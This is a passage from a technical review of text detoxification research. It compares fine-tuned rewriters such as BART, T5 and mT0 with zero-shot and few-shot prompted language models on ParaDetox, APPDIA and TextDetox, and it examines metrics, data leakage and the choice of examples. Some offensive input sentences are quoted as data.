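| T5-large, prefix | 0.213 | 3.7% | 0.916 |

He and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which BART removes more toxicity and T5 preserves more meaning. The claim about T5 is doubtful, because similarity to the input also rises when a model fails to remove an insult. They also describe the T5 outputs as more fluent, but only T5-large had a lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text) than BART, at 405 against 438.

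The comparison probably makes BART look better than it is. He and colleagues split 11,939 sentences into training and test sets. The original ParaDetox training set has the same number of sentences, so BART had apparently seen the test sentences during its own training. Prefix tuning may therefore come closer to full fine-tuning than the table shows.

Results on a smaller corpus called Parallel, with 886 training pairs and 222 test pairs, cast some doubt on the idea that 1,000 pairs are enough. T5-base with a prefix trained on the 886 pairs left an average toxicity of 0.408. With a prefix trained on ParaDetox, the same model scored 0.251 on the same test sentences, close to BART's 0.242. Full fine-tuning did not make up for the shortage of data. T5-large scored 0.437 when fully fine-tuned on the 886 pairs, compared with 0.396 for its prefix version. Training made only five passes over the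 pairs, though, and more might have helped both versions.

### What the models leave in place

The most common failure is leaving the text unchanged. When He and colleagues examined the 88 outputs of the prefix-tuned T5-large that still scored above 0.7 for toxicity, they found that the model had repeated its input in 52. In another 27, it had edited the text but left something offensive. For example, it removed "idiot" from a sentence but kept the recommendation of a slap on the head. In six, the human reference was identical to the toxic original.

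After pre-training, these models copy their input by default, so they need to recognise something that needs changing before they edit it. Text from unfamiliar sources provides fewer such cues. Khondaker and colleagues ran the ParaDetox version of BART on seven datasets from outside its training sources. On average, a classifier labelled 68% of the outputs non-toxic, compared with 90% on the ParaDetox test set. The results ranged from 88% on posts from the extremist forum Stormfront to 24% on HateCheck, a set of artificial sentences for testing hate speech detectors. Similarity on HateCheck was 0.88, so the model changed very little.

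Some of this decline comes from the choice of sentences. ParaDetox excludes texts that workers could not rewrite without changing the meaning, while Khondaker and colleagues kept them. When a model leaves a purely hateful sentence unchanged, the toxicity remains, but no neutral rewrite could have kept the meaning.

Disguised spellings are a clearer weakness, because people can read them easily. Khondaker and colleagues wrote 15 test sentences, most with an offensive word altered by a symbol or an odd spelling, and checked the rewrites by hand. The ParaDetox BART removed the toxicity and kept the meaning in two of them. It returned "what a rub_ish excuse for a reason" unchanged, and it also left the disguised word intact in most of the other failures. This is probably because the symbol splits the word into unfamiliar tokens, which the model copies as it would a name or a typing error.

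BART trained on the ChatGPT rewrites handled eight of the 15 sentences, and a Llama 2 model trained to explain the toxicity before rewriting handled 12. Fifteen sentences are too few for precise rates, but the difference between two and eight is large for the same network, so the architecture is only part of the problem.

A larger automatic test seems to contradict this. Khondaker and colleagues generated 5,000 short sentences of the form "What a …", each ending in a toxic word with one character inserted or replaced. One toxicity classifier labelled 93% of the ParaDetox BART's outputs non-toxic, and a second labelled 85% non-toxic. The first classifier may well have missed the disguised words too, in which case it would have counted unchanged sentences as successes. The hand-checked test is better evidence, even though it is smaller.

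He et al. got a more encouraging result when they disguised toxic words differently, by repeating letters or inserting spaces. Across 100 sentences altered this way, the average toxicity of the prefix-tuned T5-large outputs rose only from 0.357 to 0.402. That test also relies on an automatic toxicity score, so it could miss some of the same failures.

### mT0-XL and preference training

The strongest successor to these models in TextDetox 2024 was mT0-XL, a multilingual relative of T5 with 3.7 billion parameters. In *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it with four passes over 74,900 pairs, including 19,700 in English, 11,100 in Russian, and the 400 development pairs for each of the nine languages.

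The remaining 40,500 pairs were machine translations of the English corpus into the other eight languages. Translation often made neutral sentences toxic or toxic ones neutral, so the team kept only pairs in which each original and its translation had a similarity of at least 0.8 and a classifier confirmed that the toxic side was still toxic and the neutral side still neutral. Only about a quarter of the translated pairs passed, and Amharic lost the most.

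The team then applied ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected. ORPO adds a term to the usual loss that decreases as the odds of the preferred output rise relative to the rejected one.

The fine-tuned model generated several candidates for each sentence, and the team ranked them automatically by multiplying a similarity score by a non-toxicity score. The top candidate became the preferred output and the others became rejected outputs. This ranking can favor a rewrite that changes the meaning. For a sentence beginning "hopefully turks are not dumb enough", the preferred rewrite says that Turkish people "are not naive enough", which turns a hope into a statement of fact. A rejected candidate kept the hope, though it misspelled "hopefully".

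ORPO raised the average J over nine languages from 0.515 to 0.523. The preference data came from the competition's test inputs, without the human references. The ranking used the same kinds of similarity and toxicity models as the official scoring, so some of this small gain may reflect a better fit to the metrics.

Most of the improvement over BART came before ORPO. On the 600 English sentences of TextDetox 2024, the BART trained on ParaDetox scored 0.51, while mT0-XL scored 0.593 before ORPO and 0.602 after it. The larger model, the additional pairs and the selection among candidates could all have contributed, and the published results do not separate their effects. Size alone did not determine the score, since a 13-billion-parameter version of mT0 averaged 0.500. However, the team trained only a small set of added weights in that model, while they updated all of mT0-XL.

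Rykov and colleagues came first in the automatic evaluation and second in the human evaluation. They released their model publicly, and it became the fine-tuned baseline for TextDetox 2025. Among that year's entries, *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes work on a massively multilingual model for languages with little data, and *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) combines rewriting with a list of toxic words and a classifier.

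## Zero-shot prompting against the fine-tuned models

Zero-shot prompting needs no parallel corpus or training, so it is the easiest way to set up a rewriter. On English test sets, GPT-3.5 scores slightly above BART on ParaDetox but well below T5 on APPDIA, and GPT-4 scores slightly below mT0 on TextDetox 2025. Small open models from 2023 do much worse. The GPT models remove more toxicity than the fine-tuned rewriters but also change more of the sentence, so their rank depends largely on how a benchmark weighs removing toxicity against preserving the original text.

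### GPT-3.5 on ParaDetox and APPDIA

Pesaranghader and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a zero-shot instruction to change only the offensive words. A model that followed it exactly would edit much as the ParaDetox crowd workers did, replacing "moron" with "person" and leaving the rest unchanged.

The table compares the results with those of fine-tuned models. DiffuDetox is a diffusion model, which generates text by gradually removing noise, and its developers also trained it on parallel data.

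| Test set | Rewriter | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| ParaDetox | BART | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ParaDetox | DiffuDetox | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| APPDIA | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| APPDIA | T5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| APPDIA | BART | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Pesaranghader and colleagues copied the fine-tuned models' ParaDetox scores from earlier papers instead of running the models themselves. For APPDIA, they scored the earlier models' existing outputs with their own metrics, which makes that comparison a little more secure. The copied BART score is probably sound, since Khondaker and colleagues reproduced it.

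GPT-3.5's lead over BART on ParaDetox is only 0.02, and it depends on fluency. With BART's fluency of 0.89 in place of 0.99, the zero-shot scores would multiply to

0.97 × 0.74 × 0.89 ≈ 0.64

which is below BART's 0.68. If BART's outputs had the fluency of GPT-3.5's instead, its scores would multiply to 0.89 × 0.86 × 0.99 ≈ 0.76. A developer might recover some of this difference just by correcting BART's capital letters and punctuation.

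On APPDIA, however, GPT-3.5 and T5 are equally fluent. GPT-3.5 scores 15 points higher than T5 on style accuracy but 24 points lower on similarity, and its J is 0.09 lower, a large gap even for a test set of about 200 comments. To match T5's J with the same style accuracy and fluency, GPT-3.5 would have needed a similarity of about 0.74, the score it got on ParaDetox.

It is unclear why GPT-3.5 changes the APPDIA comments so much more. The human references have a similarity of 0.77 on both corpora, so the experts who rewrote APPDIA stayed about as close to the original text as the ParaDetox crowd workers did. The offence in the Reddit comments may be spread over more of the wording, which would give the model more to replace. GPT-3.5 also cleans up more than the experts thought necessary. The classifier labels 97% of its APPDIA outputs non-toxic, compared with 87% of the human references.

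These results are still fairly encouraging for a developer without training pairs. GPT-3.5 scored 0.70 without any, while BART scored 0.68 after training on the whole ParaDetox training set and only 0.62 when Logacheva and colleagues trained it on 1,000 pairs. However, T5 clearly beat GPT-3.5 on APPDIA after training on only about 1,600 pairs, so a modest corpus can be enough for a fine-tuned model to do better.

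### GPT-4 and o3-mini on TextDetox 2025

The organisers of TextDetox 2025 included prompted models among their baselines. Dementieva and colleagues wrote one basic detoxification prompt and used it without examples for several OpenAI models. Their English results cover two of these, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025. (The overview calls o3-mini "GPT-3.5" at one point, but the version name next to it is that of o3-mini.)

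The fine-tuned baselines are mT0-XL and, for English, BART trained on ParaDetox. STA here is the 2025 toxicity score.

| Rewriter | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.920 | 0.872 | 0.893 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.982 | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.708 |
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 0.981 | 0.768 | 0.904 | 0.688 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.918 | 0.851 | 0.862 | 0.684 |

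Prompted GPT-4 scores between the two fine-tuned models, 0.019 below mT0 and 0.024 above BART.

GPT-4 trails mT0 in J almost entirely because its SIM is lower. The two models have nearly the same FL, and raising GPT-4's toxicity score from 0.982 to the maximum of 1 would lift its J only to about 0.72, just short of mT0.

The newer o3-mini scores lower overall than GPT-4, with a slightly higher FL but a lower SIM. Its toxicity score is practically the same, so its additional changes to the sentences did not measurably reduce toxicity. Other scoring methods can reverse this order, and an LLM judge rated o3-mini level with the best system in English.

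mT0 had one advantage that has nothing to do with the choice between fine-tuning and prompting. Its preference training used the 2024 test inputs, which are also the English test sentences of 2025. That training raised its English J by only 0.009 under the 2024 scoring. The two scales are not comparable, but a similar effect in 2025 would explain part of the 0.019 gap and probably not all of it.

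Dementieva and colleagues conclude from these baselines that good detoxification still needs either fine-tuning or advanced prompting, and that prompting alone appears insufficient. They base this on an average over nine languages, where mT0 leads GPT-4 by 0.038, twice the gap in English. The English results support a weaker conclusion, since one basic prompt, with a version of GPT-4 that was already two years old, came within 0.02 of a specialised model.

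### Why similarity drops

J is roughly the product of the three average scores, so dividing each of a prompted model's scores by the fine-tuned model's shows how much that component contributes to the difference in J. Values above 1 in the table favour the prompted model.

| Test set | Comparison | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | GPT-3.5 / BART | 1.09 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
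| APPDIA | GPT-3.5 / T5 | 1.18 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| TextDetox 2025 | GPT-4 / mT0 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| TextDetox 2025 | o3-mini / mT0 | 1.07 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| TextDetox 2025 | GPT-4 / BART | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The prompted model always does better at removing toxicity and worse on similarity. If fluency (FL) is left out and only the STA and SIM ratios are multiplied, the fine-tuned model wins the first four comparisons, and GPT-4 and BART are practically level. In both comparisons where the prompted model has the higher J, most or all of its lead comes from FL.

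A low SIM can mean that a rewrite lost some of the original meaning, or only that it expressed the same meaning in other words. Pesaranghader and colleagues print several zero-shot outputs with two combined scores: the average of STA and SIM, and the product of all three metrics. These are enough to calculate each output's SIM.

| Toxic input | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Classifier | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
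| A threat to come to someone's house and cut them if they change the writer's edits | "Please refrain from modifying any of my edits", then a vague warning of consequences | non-toxic | 0.50 |
| "not even from brainless, hypocritical marxist pigs." | "not even from individuals who lack critical thinking and hold contradictory views", then a mention of Marxist ideology | non-toxic | 0.60 |
| An obscene demand to leave, calling someone the worst of the worst | "Please leave, my friend. You are the least desirable of all." | toxic | 0.42 |

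The first rewrite drops the threat of violence, which was most of the original message. The second keeps both accusations, changing "brainless" to a lack of critical thinking and "hypocritical" to contradictory views. It is long-winded but much more faithful than the first, yet its similarity score is only 0.10 higher. The third is politely worded but still insulting, so the classifier's verdict, which gives it a J of 0, seems reasonable. None of the three follows the instruction to keep the remaining words.

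The paper shows fine-tuned and zero-shot outputs side by side for only two sentences, which it presents as failures. The one from ParaDetox is "west is the spoiled shit.", where "west" apparently means the Western world.

- BART produced "west is spoiled.", which deletes the swear word and keeps the rest.
- GPT-3.5 took West to be a person and wrote 18 words about someone who grew up with many privileges and tends to act entitled.
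- The human reference is "west is bad".

In the APPDIA sentence, the writer wishes to spit unvaccinated saliva on someone and their family.

- T5 produced "i wish i could be more unvaccinated.", which makes little sense.
- GPT-3.5 expressed the hope that the saliva would not touch the person or their loved ones, which reverses the wish.
- The human reference keeps the hostility, with a wish to "weaponize" the saliva.

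Two hand-picked failures cannot show how often each kind of error occurs, but they are consistent with the scores. BART and T5 copy the input by default, so their mistakes tend to be insults left in place or sentences damaged by a deletion. GPT-3.5 tends to write a new sentence, and its mistakes are harder to notice because the result reads well. In these two examples, a moderator who saw only the rewrite would probably notice T5's error but not GPT-3.5's.

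Pesaranghader and colleagues describe the zero-shot outputs as verbose and complete paraphrases of the original, and attribute the low similarity to drastic changes of style. Part of the cause may be that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences for safe and helpful answers, which probably encourages full, courteous sentences even when the instruction asks the model to replace a few words. The model can edit more lightly, since adding five random ParaDetox examples to the prompt raised its similarity from 0.74 to 0.85.

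Two gaps in the evidence make it hard to judge how much the low similarity matters. The three annotators hired by Pesaranghader and colleagues compared only a few-shot version of GPT-3.5 with the fine-tuned models, so people did not evaluate the zero-shot outputs. Each model's zero-shot results also come from a single instruction. Another wording might have produced lighter edits, and neither Pesaranghader and colleagues nor Dementieva and colleagues report how much scores vary between prompts.

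### Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2

Khondaker and colleagues tested three open 7-billion-parameter models: Alpaca and Vicuna, which other research groups had built on Meta's Llama, and Meta's own Llama 2 Chat. They used ChatGPT only to write training data and did not test any GPT model as a rewriter. They prompted the models to rewrite text in non-toxic language, preserving the meaning as much as possible, without explanations or additions. Unlike the instruction for GPT-3.5, their prompt did not limit changes to the offensive words.

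The scores below are for the ParaDetox test set and use the same metrics as before. The last row is for a Llama 2 model that the team fine-tuned on the ParaDetox pairs.

| Rewriter | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Alpaca, zero-shot | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Vicuna, zero-shot | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 Chat, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
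| Llama 2, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

All three prompted models have almost the same joint score, well below BART's and not far above the Delete baseline's 0.46, but they behave quite differently. Alpaca stays close to the original and leaves a third of the sentences toxic, while Llama 2 Chat removes nearly all the toxicity and loses much of the content. Vicuna is in between.

Alpaca and Vicuna both have lower style accuracy than BART, so prompted models do not always remove more toxicity than fine-tuned ones. Here, only Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained extensively for safety, follows the pattern seen with the GPT models.

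The two Llama 2 rows are the closest to a controlled comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, because the models are the same size and from the same family, although one started from the chat version and the other from the base version. Their style accuracy differs by 0.03 and their fluency is the same, but fine-tuning raises similarity from 0.57 to 0.86, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.26 difference in J. The fine-tuned Llama 2 also scores 0.08 higher than zero-shot GPT-3.5 on the same test set. Their fluency is within 0.01, so GPT-3.5's fluency advantage over BART disappears against a more modern fine-tuned model.

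The open models have low similarity because they often do not rewrite the sentence at all, whereas GPT-3.5 paraphrases too freely. Khondaker and colleagues found many refusals from the open models, which also tend to answer a toxic question instead of rephrasing it, or to continue the conversation when the toxic text reads like a chat message.

In one sample, a Wikipedia user complains that someone else can add things to his user page while his own additions to theirs disappear, and ends with an insult. Alpaca copied the complaint and replaced the insult, producing "You're the problem, polite person." Vicuna responded as if it were the person he was complaining to, and offered to help him create a more balanced user page. A toxicity classifier would probably accept Vicuna's fluent, courteous answer, even though it leaves out the complaint entirely.

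On the seven datasets from other platforms, the prompted models do far worse.

| Rewriter | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned on ParaDetox | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Alpaca, zero-shot | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Vicuna, zero-shot | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 Chat, zero-shot | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuned on ParaDetox | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

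The ParaDetox results deserve more weight than those from the other platforms. Alpaca's similarity drops from 0.81 on ParaDetox to 0.18, yet it changed only a few words in several of the printed samples from the other platforms. The percentages also suggest that the team scored the prompted models on slightly different sets of sentences from BART. On the Fox News comments, for example, BART's scores are whole percentages, which fit 100 sentences, while Alpaca's fit 91. That difference is too small to explain the drop in similarity.

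Khondaker and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy instruction-tuned models for detoxification without further fine-tuning. This is reasonable advice for the three models they tested, but too broad as a general rule. On the same ParaDetox sentences, GPT-3.5 had about the same style accuracy as Llama 2 Chat and a higher similarity score (0.74 compared with 0.57). The prompts differed, so the model alone may not explain the better result, but it still shows that a general model can do the task without fine-tuning.

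### Models released in 2026

A search of recent preprints found no comparable English score on ParaDetox or TextDetox for a model released in 2026. The newest model in the comparisons above is o3-mini, from January 2025, and the others date from 2023. Later models may well be better at following an instruction to replace only the offensive words, which would raise their similarity scores, but this is a guess until someone measures it with the same metrics.

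Two papers from 2026 score rewrites in ways that look similar but give different numbers. *AMEND* (2026), which tests a system of several cooperating language-model agents on ParaDetox sentences, counts a rewrite as non-toxic if it contains no word from a fixed list. It replaces SIM with the overlap in words between the output and the human reference:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in output + words in reference)

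If the reference in the running example is "so why would anyone believe this person?", the freer rewrite "Why should we trust him?" shares only "why" with it and scores 2 × 1 / (5 + 7) ≈ 0.17, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The other crowd worker's rewrite, with "somebody like him", scores 0.67. Like the ChrF1 metric of TextDetox 2024, this formula would penalise a zero-shot model heavily for using different words from the reference.

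*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), a paper on training language models to detoxify their own text, computes J from the same STA, SIM and FL metrics but takes the cube root of their product. This moves every score towards 1 and makes differences look smaller. BART's 0.68 on ParaDetox would become 0.88 and GPT-3.5's 0.70 would become 0.89, while Delete's 0.46 would become 0.77. A J of 0.88 in that paper therefore doesn't show progress over the fine-tuned BART of 2022.

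## How much few-shot examples help, and which ones

A few example pairs in the prompt make GPT-3.5 edit more lightly, which raises its joint score on ParaDetox from 0.70 to between 0.75 and 0.77. Randomly chosen pairs produce most of that gain. Choosing pairs from the training corpus that resemble the input sentence adds a little more, but the prompted model then needs the same corpus as a fine-tuned one.

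### Three ways to pick the examples

Pesaranghader and colleagues tested prompts with 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 examples and compared three ways of picking them from the training data.

The simplest way to choose examples is to draw pairs at random. The team does not say whether it drew new pairs for each test sentence or used the same pairs for all of them.

Word matching lists the toxic words in the new sentence and keeps every pair in the training corpus whose toxic side contains at least one of them. It then picks the required number of these pairs without ranking them. For the running example, it would collect sentences containing "moron", whatever else they were about.

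Embedding matching selects training pairs by meaning. An encoder embeds the new sentence and the toxic side of every pair, and the pairs whose toxic side has the highest cosine similarity to the new sentence go into the prompt. For the running example, these might include a sentence that calls a politician a liar without using the word "moron". The encoder is a different model from the one that calculates SIM, so a higher SIM is not simply a result of using the same model to choose the examples and score the output.

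In a sample prompt from the paper, three example pairs come before the new sentence, and each shows a different kind of edit. The first rewrite deletes an insulting sentence, the second replaces "stupid" with "pointless", and the third rewords "Your as dumb as a rock." as "That is not very smart."

### Results on ParaDetox

The table gives the published few-shot results for GPT-3.5, with the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores for comparison.

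| Test set | Rewriter | Examples | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| ParaDetox | GPT-3.5, random | 5 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| ParaDetox | GPT-3.5, word match | 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| ParaDetox | GPT-3.5, embedding match | 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| ParaDetox | BART, fine-tuned | – | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
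| APPDIA | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| APPDIA | GPT-3.5, random | 8 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| APPDIA | GPT-3.5, word match | 10 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| APPDIA | GPT-3.5, embedding match | 10 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| APPDIA | T5, fine-tuned | – | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

On ParaDetox, the whole gain in J comes from similarity. Random examples raised SIM from 0.74 to 0.85, which alone would have raised J to about 0.97 × 0.85 × 0.99 ≈ 0.82. J was only 0.75 because style accuracy and fluency fell.

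The examples probably made the few-shot outputs more similar to the input. Only the zero-shot prompt includes an instruction to use the remaining words, so the difference in wording alone should have made the few-shot outputs less similar.

Random pairs account for 0.05 of the total gain of 0.07. Five of them are enough to show that a ParaDetox rewrite is short and mostly repeats the original, which is true for nearly every test sentence. Relevant pairs also give information about a particular insult or topic, which adds the other 0.02, or about 15 more good outputs out of 671.

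Few-shot GPT-3.5 also leads BART more solidly than the zero-shot version, whose lead depended on fluency. If few-shot GPT-3.5 had BART's fluency of 0.89, its embedding-match scores would still multiply to 0.93 × 0.87 × 0.89 ≈ 0.72, compared with BART's 0.68.

Lighter editing leaves more insults in place. The classifier labels about 20 of the 671 zero-shot outputs toxic, compared with about 47 for embedding matching and 67 for word matching. Word matching has the highest similarity and the lowest style accuracy on both corpora, perhaps because its examples draw attention to one word. In one sample, GPT-3.5 with word-matched examples rewrote "not even from brainless, hypocritical marxist pigs" by replacing "pigs" with "supporters" but kept "brainless, hypocritical."

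Some of the lost style accuracy comes from the classifier. For the APPDIA comment that obscenely tells someone to leave, two of the three few-shot prompts produced "please leave dude. one of the worst!", which the classifier labels non-toxic. The third produced "please leave, dude. you are one of the worst!", which it labels toxic. The two rewrites mean the same thing, but the first gets a J of 0.78 and the second gets 0.

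A rewrite can also score well while keeping too much of the original. In one example, the writer threatens to come to someone's house and cut them. The word-match output only changes "cut you" to "confront you" and gets a J of 0.95. The embedding-match output replaces the visit with a warning that "there will be consequences" and gets 0.69. A moderator would probably prefer the second, since the first still contains a threat to turn up at someone's home.

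### Results on APPDIA

Examples help GPT-3.5 more on APPDIA, where its zero-shot similarity was much lower. Random pairs raise J from 0.61 to 0.69, and embedding matching raises it to 0.70, the best few-shot result and the same score as the fine-tuned T5. With embedding matching, GPT-3.5 removes more toxicity than T5 (0.93 against 0.82) but stays less close to the original (0.81 against 0.88). The annotators hired by Pesaranghader and colleagues preferred the GPT-3.5 outputs in at least three quarters of the comparisons, so J may understate their quality.

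Examples make the outputs shorter but do not correct misunderstandings. For "west is the spoiled shit.", GPT-3.5 wrote 18 words without examples and four or five with them, but with random examples it still treated "west" as a person ("west is the spoiled person."). For the APPDIA sentence about spitting unvaccinated saliva on someone and their family, random and word-matched examples both produced "I wish you and your family well.", which reverses the writer's wish, as the zero-shot version did.

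### How the team chose the number of examples

The published few-shot scores are probably a little too high. Pesaranghader and colleagues tried five prompt sizes for each selection method and reported only the best one because of a page limit. They do not mention using separate data to choose it. APPDIA has a development set they could have used for this, but they describe using only the test set for their experiments.

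If the team chose by test score, each few-shot method had five chances to get a good result and the zero-shot prompt had one. That advantage is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.05 or more, but it could easily explain the 0.01 difference between random and matched examples on APPDIA, which amounts to two or three comments.

Omitting the other sizes also makes it impossible to tell whether one example would have been nearly as good as five. Both matching methods did best with ten examples, the largest number tested, so more examples might have raised the scores further.

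### Number and order

Som, Sikka and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrations Are All You Need*, fill in part of this gap. They put up to 40 examples in a prompt and tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003, several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Instead of J, they mainly report BLEU, which measures how closely an output matches the wording of the human reference:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

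Here pₙ is the fraction of n-word sequences in the output that also appear in the reference, and B lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. BLEU has the same weakness as ChrF1. If the reference is "so why would anyone believe this person?" and the question mark counts as a word, the unchanged insult scores 100 × (7/8 · 5/7 · 4/6 · 3/5)^¼ ≈ 71.

With the closest matches as examples, BLEU rose quickly up to ten examples for the OpenAI models and up to four for Vicuna. Going from 10 to 40 examples added only 2 to 5 BLEU points on ParaDetox and APPDIA. Som and colleagues say the gains slowed because each further example was less relevant. Vicuna could not use long prompts, and often produced empty or incomprehensible text when given more than ten examples.

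With ten examples, the pairs most similar to the new sentence usually gave a higher BLEU than random pairs, and random pairs sometimes did better than the least similar ones. Putting the closest match first often worked better than putting it last, next to the new sentence.

The small gains from more elaborate selection hardly justified the extra time. Som and colleagues also tried MMR, which picks examples that are relevant but not too similar to one another. Its best version gained 1.0 BLEU points on ParaDetox and 1.4 on APPDIA, but it took almost five seconds per sentence to compare the texts, while ordinary embeddings took a few thousandths of a second.

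The model version made a larger difference than the number or choice of examples. With ten examples on APPDIA, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.8 and the November version scored 57.1. Thirty more examples raised the June version's score by less than five points.

The study's third corpus pairs rude lines from film and television subtitles with polite versions written by the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On this corpus, the same model scored a higher BLEU with no examples than with 40. Som and colleagues believe this is because the model had written the references. If so, its output already resembled them in style without examples, which suggests that examples mainly teach a model how the reference writers edit and do little to improve its general ability to rewrite.

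### Leaving out the instruction

A few-shot prompt can consist of examples alone, with no instruction, so that the model has to infer the task. Som and colleagues found that such prompts scored about as well on BLEU as prompts with both examples and an instruction. A poorly chosen instruction could lower the score, and Vicuna's outputs were closer to the references on ParaDetox and APPDIA without an instruction.

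However, prompts without an instruction produced more toxic outputs. With text-davinci-003 on APPDIA, they left a good deal of the original offence in place, and other models behaved similarly. Toxicity also depended more on the choice of examples when there was no instruction, and the closest matches left much less of it than random pairs did.

On both ParaDetox and APPDIA, an instruction alone gives the least toxic outputs, examples alone give the most toxic, and using both gives intermediate toxicity and the highest BLEU. This agrees with the GPT-3.5 results above, where adding examples raised similarity and lowered style accuracy. The instruction is to remove offence, and the examples show how little of the sentence usually has to change.

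### Closer to the reference, but not better liked

A higher BLEU score did not mean that a person preferred the output. One annotator rated samples of 150 APPDIA and 200 ParaDetox rewrites from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written each text. Toxicity in the table is an automatic score from 0 to 100, and GPT-3.5 is the June version.

| Test set | Rewriter | BLEU | Toxicity | Human rating |
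|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPDIA | Human references | – | 14.4 | 3.68 |
| APPDIA | BART, fine-tuned | 65.0 | 25.9 | 3.42 |
| APPDIA | text-davinci-003, 40 examples | 60.9 | 12.7 | 3.77 |
| APPDIA | text-davinci-003, 10 examples | 56.8 | 11.6 | 3.98 |
| APPDIA | GPT-3.5, 40 examples | 50.4 | 10.1 | 4.11 |
| APPDIA | GPT-3.5, 10 examples | 45.8 | 7.0 | 4.24 |
| ParaDetox | Human references | – | 6.6 | 3.77 |
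| ParaDetox | BART, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 82.0 | 2.82 |
| ParaDetox | text-davinci-003, 40 examples | 70.1 | 6.2 | 4.22 |
| ParaDetox | text-davinci-003, 10 examples | 68.2 | 6.5 | 4.34 |
| ParaDetox | Vicuna, 10 examples | 52.8 | 10.0 | 4.53 |

Among the five systems listed for APPDIA, those with higher BLEU got lower ratings from the annotator. The annotator also rated all the prompted models above the human references, so 40 examples make a model's rewrites more like the references, which this annotator liked less. The individual differences in rating between 10 and 40 examples are small, though, and might not appear with another rater.

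The rating scale favours heavier editing. A rewrite that is inoffensive but "somewhat distinct in meaning" gets a 4, while one that preserves the meaning but could be less offensive gets a 3. A rater who cared more about meaning could have ranked the systems differently.

Som and colleagues conclude that few-shot outputs are on average 76% less toxic than those of the fine-tuned models. This figure depends heavily on BART's toxicity score of 82 on ParaDetox, which is hard to believe. The original toxic sentences score 88.6 on the same scale, so BART would have removed almost none of the toxicity, but in the earlier tests about 90% of the same model's outputs were non-toxic.

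The team may have scored outputs that were mostly copies of the input. Copies would get a high BLEU score, as the running example shows, and would deserve a rating of around 3, close to the annotator's 2.82. In the more believable APPDIA comparison, text-davinci-003 with ten examples left 55% less toxicity than BART and 42% less than T5.

### Three fixed examples for GPT-4o-mini

All the methods so far choose examples from a large collection. One team in TextDetox 2025 used the small model GPT-4o-mini. According to Dementieva and colleagues, the team gave it a fixed instruction and the same three examples for every sentence in a language. Its English results resemble those of GPT-3.5. They have higher similarity but lower style accuracy than those of zero-shot GPT-4.

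| Rewriter | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.920 | 0.872 | 0.893 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three fixed examples | 0.941 | 0.848 | 0.904 | 0.726 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.982 | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o-mini, masking and examples | 0.917 | 0.850 | 0.743 | 0.583 |

GPT-4o-mini nearly ties with mT0, but it is unclear how much the examples contributed, because the models and their instructions also differ. *HF_Detox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Farid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) also describes a few-shot setup, but the two prompts printed in the paper contain no example pairs. The longer prompt includes an instruction not to add or remove anything except toxic words, which could raise similarity without any examples.

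The two accounts may describe different submissions. Farid and colleagues report a J of 0.727 for English, almost the same as the official 0.726, but 0.613 for Hebrew, where the official table has 0.489.

The last row is from another team that prompted GPT-4o-mini with examples. The team's program masked the toxic words and gave the model both the masked and the original sentence. Similarity and style accuracy are close to those of the first GPT-4o-mini entry, but FL is about as low as for unedited toxic sentences, so a few-shot prompt does not guarantee a good result.

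### Comparing systems with equal data

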